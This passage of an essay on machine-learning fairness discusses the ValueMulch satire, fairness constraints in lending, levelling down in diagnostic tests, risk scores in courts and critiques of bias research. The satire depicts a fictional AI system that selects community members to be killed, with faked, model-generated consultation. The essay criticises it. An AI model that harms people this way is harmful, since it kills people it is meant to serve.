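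The fictional team collects 10,378 entries from 32 communities. It compares the rate at which the model selects members of each group, such as immigrants, disabled people or dissidents, to be killed with the rate the community prefers. A smaller difference counts as better alignment. If a community wants its dissidents killed, the model therefore gets a perfect score for that group when it selects them at the community's preferred rate.

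The procedure is a sham. The company buys personal data from brokers without telling anyone. The team discards complaints about the selections and replaces them with survey answers generated by a model. The survey lets people choose only between ways of mulching, though one resident is grateful to have a say in how the AI decides to kill. Residents can opt out by paying a monthly fee or reaching a minimum "social utility" score.

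A defender of procedural accounts can fairly reply that no real democratic procedure works like this, but an honest one could produce the same result. If 900 of 1,000 residents vote, after a free debate, to mulch the other 100, the model that carries out their decision still kills 100 people. So ValueMulch refutes a purely procedural account, but not the more common view, shared by Berendt, that a procedure needs some fixed content such as basic rights. ValueMulch also gives a practical reason to include "no system at all" among the options when a city or company consults people.

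Hong and colleagues say in a note that they do not regard all alignment work as evil. They object that treating values as a technical problem is not enough if systems built that way can still do harm. Most real work on pluralistic alignment concerns questions on which decent people differ, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, and it makes sense to follow different communities' preferences on those questions.

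### A stricter rule that helps nobody

Mulching is harmful because of its purpose. Lending has a legitimate purpose, but a fairness rule for lenders can still do damage.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, treat each favourable decision as a good that somebody receives. They define a group's welfare as the share of its members who get one:

welfare of a group = members approved / all members

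They then study a *support vector machine*, a standard classifier that separates likely repayers from likely defaulters with a straight line, or the equivalent of a line when there are many features. The lender wants the line that best fits the data within a fairness limit, ε (epsilon). This limit caps how strongly group membership may be associated with being on the approved side of the line, so a smaller ε is a stricter rule.

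A stricter rule can hurt the group that gets fewer loans, because it only limits the difference between the groups and the lender can meet it in whatever way costs least. Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. Under a stricter rule, it moves the line between approval and rejection and approves 45 and 28. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 17, but both groups get fewer loans and the lender's model fits the data less well.

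Hu and Chen proved that a stricter fairness rule can make one group worse off and help no one. As ε shrinks, the line shifts a little at a time, and most shifts change nobody's result. But at certain points one person crosses the line, and that person may lose a loan while nobody gains one. A regulator who always prefers the classifier with the smaller ε will therefore sometimes violate the *Pareto principle*, which is that we should not choose an outcome when everyone affected prefers another. In data on American incomes, Hu and Chen found that the welfare of men and women rose and fell as the rule tightened, and that some of the "fairer" classifiers were worse for everyone.

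The result depends on several assumptions. Every approval counts as an equal benefit, even a loan that the borrower cannot repay. The fairness limit is an easily computed proxy for demographic parity or equal opportunity, although Hu and Chen argue that many similar limits behave the same way. They show that the problem can occur but don't estimate how often it does. An analyst can check for it by calculating each group's approval rate at several values of ε and rejecting any setting that is worse for everybody.

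### Equal lending and later harm

A loan can hurt the person who receives it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to borrowers' credit scores after the lender has decided. In their model a borrower who repays gains points and one who defaults loses them. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is ρ (rho), the expected change is

gain × ρ − loss × (1 − ρ)

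In their simulations the gain is 75 points and the loss is 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if ρ is above two thirds. The lender in the earlier example earns $100 from a repaid loan and loses $200 on a default, so it also breaks even at two thirds.

Suppose this lender has 900 applicants in A and 100 in B, with scores distributed as before. In A, 60 per cent have an 80 per cent chance of repaying and the rest have a 30 per cent chance. In B, 30 people have an 80 per cent chance, 20 have a 30 per cent chance, and 50 have none. A regulator now requires demographic parity. The lender could cut A's approval rate to 30 per cent, but it would lose 270 good customers worth an average of $40 each. It does better to keep A's rate at 60 per cent and approve 60 people in B, even though it loses money on the extra loans in B.

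| Group B | Profit only | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 30 | 60 |
| Repaid | 24 | 30 |
| Defaulted | 6 | 30 |
| Total change in credit scores | +900 | −2,250 |
| Average change over 100 applicants | +9 | −22.5 |

The rule gives group B twice as many loans but lowers its average credit score. By Hu and Chen's measure, B's welfare doubles. Whether the rule does harm therefore depends partly on how one defines welfare. For someone who has just defaulted, the credit score is probably the better measure.

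This result depends on the sizes of the groups. If A and B had 100 applicants each, it would be cheaper for the lender to turn away people in A, and B's scores would be unaffected. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that demographic parity can cause too much lending to a disadvantaged group when that group is a small enough part of the population. Equal opportunity requires no change here, because the lender already meets it, but it is not always the safer measure. In other cases it can also cause too much lending, or make the lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit.

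They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity left them about as well off as lending for profit alone did. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered the average, because the bank was lending more cautiously to everyone.

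The model's most important assumption is that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. If so, a bank that seeks only profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption is plausible for a bank that loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults, but much less so for a lender that earns most of its money from late fees. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal does no harm and that a score means the same thing in both groups.

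That last assumption is often wrong in a way that strengthens the case for fairness rules. If the bank underestimates the people in B, some of the people it scores at 30 per cent are in fact good borrowers, and approving more of them will help. Liu and colleagues found that such errors make a fairness rule less likely to do harm. So the case for demographic parity is better when there is reason to think the scores are biased against a group than when the group is in fact less able to repay.

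They suggest a more direct remedy, choosing the lending policy that raises the disadvantaged group's scores the most while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, later built an algorithm that takes delayed effects into account. Its user sets a tolerance, say 5 per cent, and the algorithm keeps the chance of returning a classifier with an unfair long-term effect below that level. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods learn from past records and estimate the delayed effect from what happened after earlier decisions. A lender can do that with credit scores, but a court or an employer may never find out what happened to the people it turned away.

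### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means making groups equal by making one worse off and none better off. Suppose a test detects a disease in 90 per cent of the patients who have it in one group, and in 70 per cent of those in another. A hospital could equalise the rates by making the test worse for the first group. The test would then miss 300 of every 1,000 patients with the disease in that group, instead of 100, without helping anyone in the second group.

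Few hospitals would do this on purpose, but Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods do something similar automatically. Most of these methods look for the most accurate classifier that treats the groups equally. Changing the decisions the classifier is least certain about closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy. These occur in both groups, so the method raises the detection rate in one group and lowers it in the other until the rates are equal. The table compares the possibilities for two groups that each have 1,000 patients with the disease.

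| Policy | Found in first group | Found in second group | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 900 | 700 | 400 |
| Cut the first group to 70 per cent | 700 | 700 | 600 |
| Meet in the middle | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Raise only the second group | 900 | 800 | 300 |

Meeting in the middle helps the second group exactly as much as the last policy does, but it misses 100 more cases in the first group, which achieves nothing except equal numbers.

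Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular free toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on examples based on the toolkits' own guides. In both, the fairness method improved results for the disadvantaged group and worsened them for the advantaged one. They also cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for image recognition lowered the average detection rate in every group. Developers can easily overlook these losses because they usually report only the gap between groups, which does not show whether either group's results got worse.

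They propose *minimum rate constraints* instead of equal rates. A hospital, for example, would require the test to find at least 80 per cent of cases in every group. A developer then gains nothing by making the test worse for anyone. On the American income data, this approach raised the model's selection rate for women to match the men's, without lowering the men's. The model lost some accuracy. In medicine that usually means more false alarms, so someone still has to decide how many unnecessary scans are acceptable to find one more cancer.

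The remedy works less well when resources are scarce. An employer with ten jobs cannot select more women without selecting fewer men. If the hospital has a fixed number of scans, it may have to take some from the first group to give them to the second. The second group would then gain from the first group's loss, which Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count as levelling down.

Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to *egalitarianism*, the view that equality has value in itself. If equality were all that mattered, a city could improve matters by abolishing public housing so that nobody had any. Most egalitarians reply that they also care about how well people live, so they can say that the levelled-down hospital is better in one respect, because it is equal, but much worse overall. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen go further. On their "common good conception",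 the principle of equality itself favours states in which everyone is better off over states in which everyone is worse off.

Egalitarians can also point to cases where levelling down does some good. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody while the state argued over marriage for same-sex couples. They wanted to speed up the extension of marriage to everyone, and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. Jackson, Mississippi, also withdrew a benefit from everyone, but for the opposite reason, when it closed its public swimming pools rather than let black and white residents swim together. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. All residents equally lost the pools, but by closing them the city told black residents that it would rather have no pools than share them.

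A hospital might likewise refuse to use a test until it works for everybody, to put pressure on the manufacturer. Patients go undiagnosed in the meantime, so the refusal could be justified if the pressure works quickly. But that depends on the particular hospital and manufacturer, and an algorithm that lowers the first group's detection rate to make two numbers match does so regardless of those circumstances. The egalitarian reply defends equality as a value much better than it defends the toolkits.

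### The choice not to build

Setting a minimum rate can improve a cancer test, but it cannot show whether a court should use a risk score. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute argued about the score's errors. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that the purpose of such a score matters more.

They support this with the history of risk assessment in American courts. In the 1920s, professionals interviewed offenders to find suitable treatment. By the 1970s many people had stopped believing that treatment worked, and statisticians built scores that relied on facts such as age and criminal record. These predict crime fairly well, but no judge can change them, so a court can use the scores only to decide whom not to release. From the 1980s onward, newer tools added factors that can change, such as employment and drug use, to help choose treatment. Barabas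 and colleagues worry that enthusiasm for machine learning will bring back tools that only predict.

Prediction is especially harmful where the punishment itself causes crime. Barabas and colleagues cite a finding by Gupta and others that high bail, which often keeps people in jail until trial, increases reoffending. A defendant who loses a job and a home while in jail is more likely to be arrested again, and the new arrest makes a high risk score look correct. Equalising the score's error rates between races would not break this cycle.

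They want researchers to use machine learning to find possible causes of crime, and then to test with causal methods whether changing them helps. A prediction needs only a pattern in past records, but a claim that drug treatment prevents crime needs an experiment or a convincing substitute for one. Judges would also still have to decide whom to release in the meantime. But this approach gives courts a way to reduce the risk besides locking people up.

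Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, object to the concentration on bias in general. They give three reasons:

- Bias is a social problem, and treating it as a computational one hides its causes.
- Success can make things worse. If face recognition fails on women of colour, collecting more of their photographs makes it better at watching them.
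- Arguing about bias uses up attention that should go to whether to build a system at all. Companies can admit to bias, promise to reduce it, and carry on as though the technology were inevitable.

The second reason is the most convincing, because the same improvement can help or hurt depending on who uses it. Software that recognises faces more accurately helps someone unlock her phone, but it may not benefit someone the police want to follow at a demonstration. Leaving the software inaccurate does not protect people, because false matches can lead to wrongful arrests, so if a use is wrong, the remedy is to stop that use.

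The third reason is a claim about where attention goes, which Powles and Nissenbaum do not measure. The history of face recognition only partly supports it. Companies responded to Gender Shades by improving their products, as Powles and Nissenbaum would expect. But campaigners also used evidence of bias to argue against police use of the software, so measuring errors did not stop people from asking whether anyone should use it.

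Refusing to build or use a system can also do harm, which the satires leave out. Nobody loses anything worth having when Logan-Nolan Industries closes. But if a hospital rejects a flawed cancer test, patients may die of cancers it would have found, and if a lender abandons its model, loan officers with their own prejudices will decide instead. Whether to build a system therefore depends on what would happen without it. That comparison should not assume that someone will build the system anyway, an excuse that Hong and colleagues give their fictional researchers.

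### What technical work can still do

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept much of this criticism. The team includes the co-founder of FAT/ML and Jon Kleinberg, who helped prove the theorem about risk scores. They argue that computing research can still contribute to fundamental social change in four ways, even if it doesn't solve social problems on its own. The table adds an example of each from fairness research.

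| Role | What the research does | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Measures a social problem precisely | Counting face-analysis errors by sex and skin type |
| Formaliser | Makes people define a problem explicitly | Asking whether "need" for care means illness or past spending |
| Rebuttal | Shows what technology cannot do | Proving that a risk score cannot meet every measure of fairness |
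| Synecdoche | Uses one part of an old problem to draw attention to the whole | Reporting on COMPAS as a case of racial inequality in the courts |

Rebuttal, or using technical work to show what a system cannot do, is the best answer to Powles and Nissenbaum because it can support a decision to refuse the system. If a company promises a court a score that is fair by every measure, a mathematician can show that no such score is possible, which gives the court a reason not to buy it. Liu and colleagues similarly weakened the case for a technical fix when they showed that equal lending does not guarantee that borrowers will be better off.

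Abebe and colleagues also warn that the work carries significant risks. ValueMulch plays the role of formaliser too, since it defines respect for a community as a small difference between two killing rates. Synecdoche can have the opposite of its intended effect, because people may mistake the part for the whole. For example, a reader who learns about unequal bail decisions from an article on COMPAS may conclude that the courts only need a better score.
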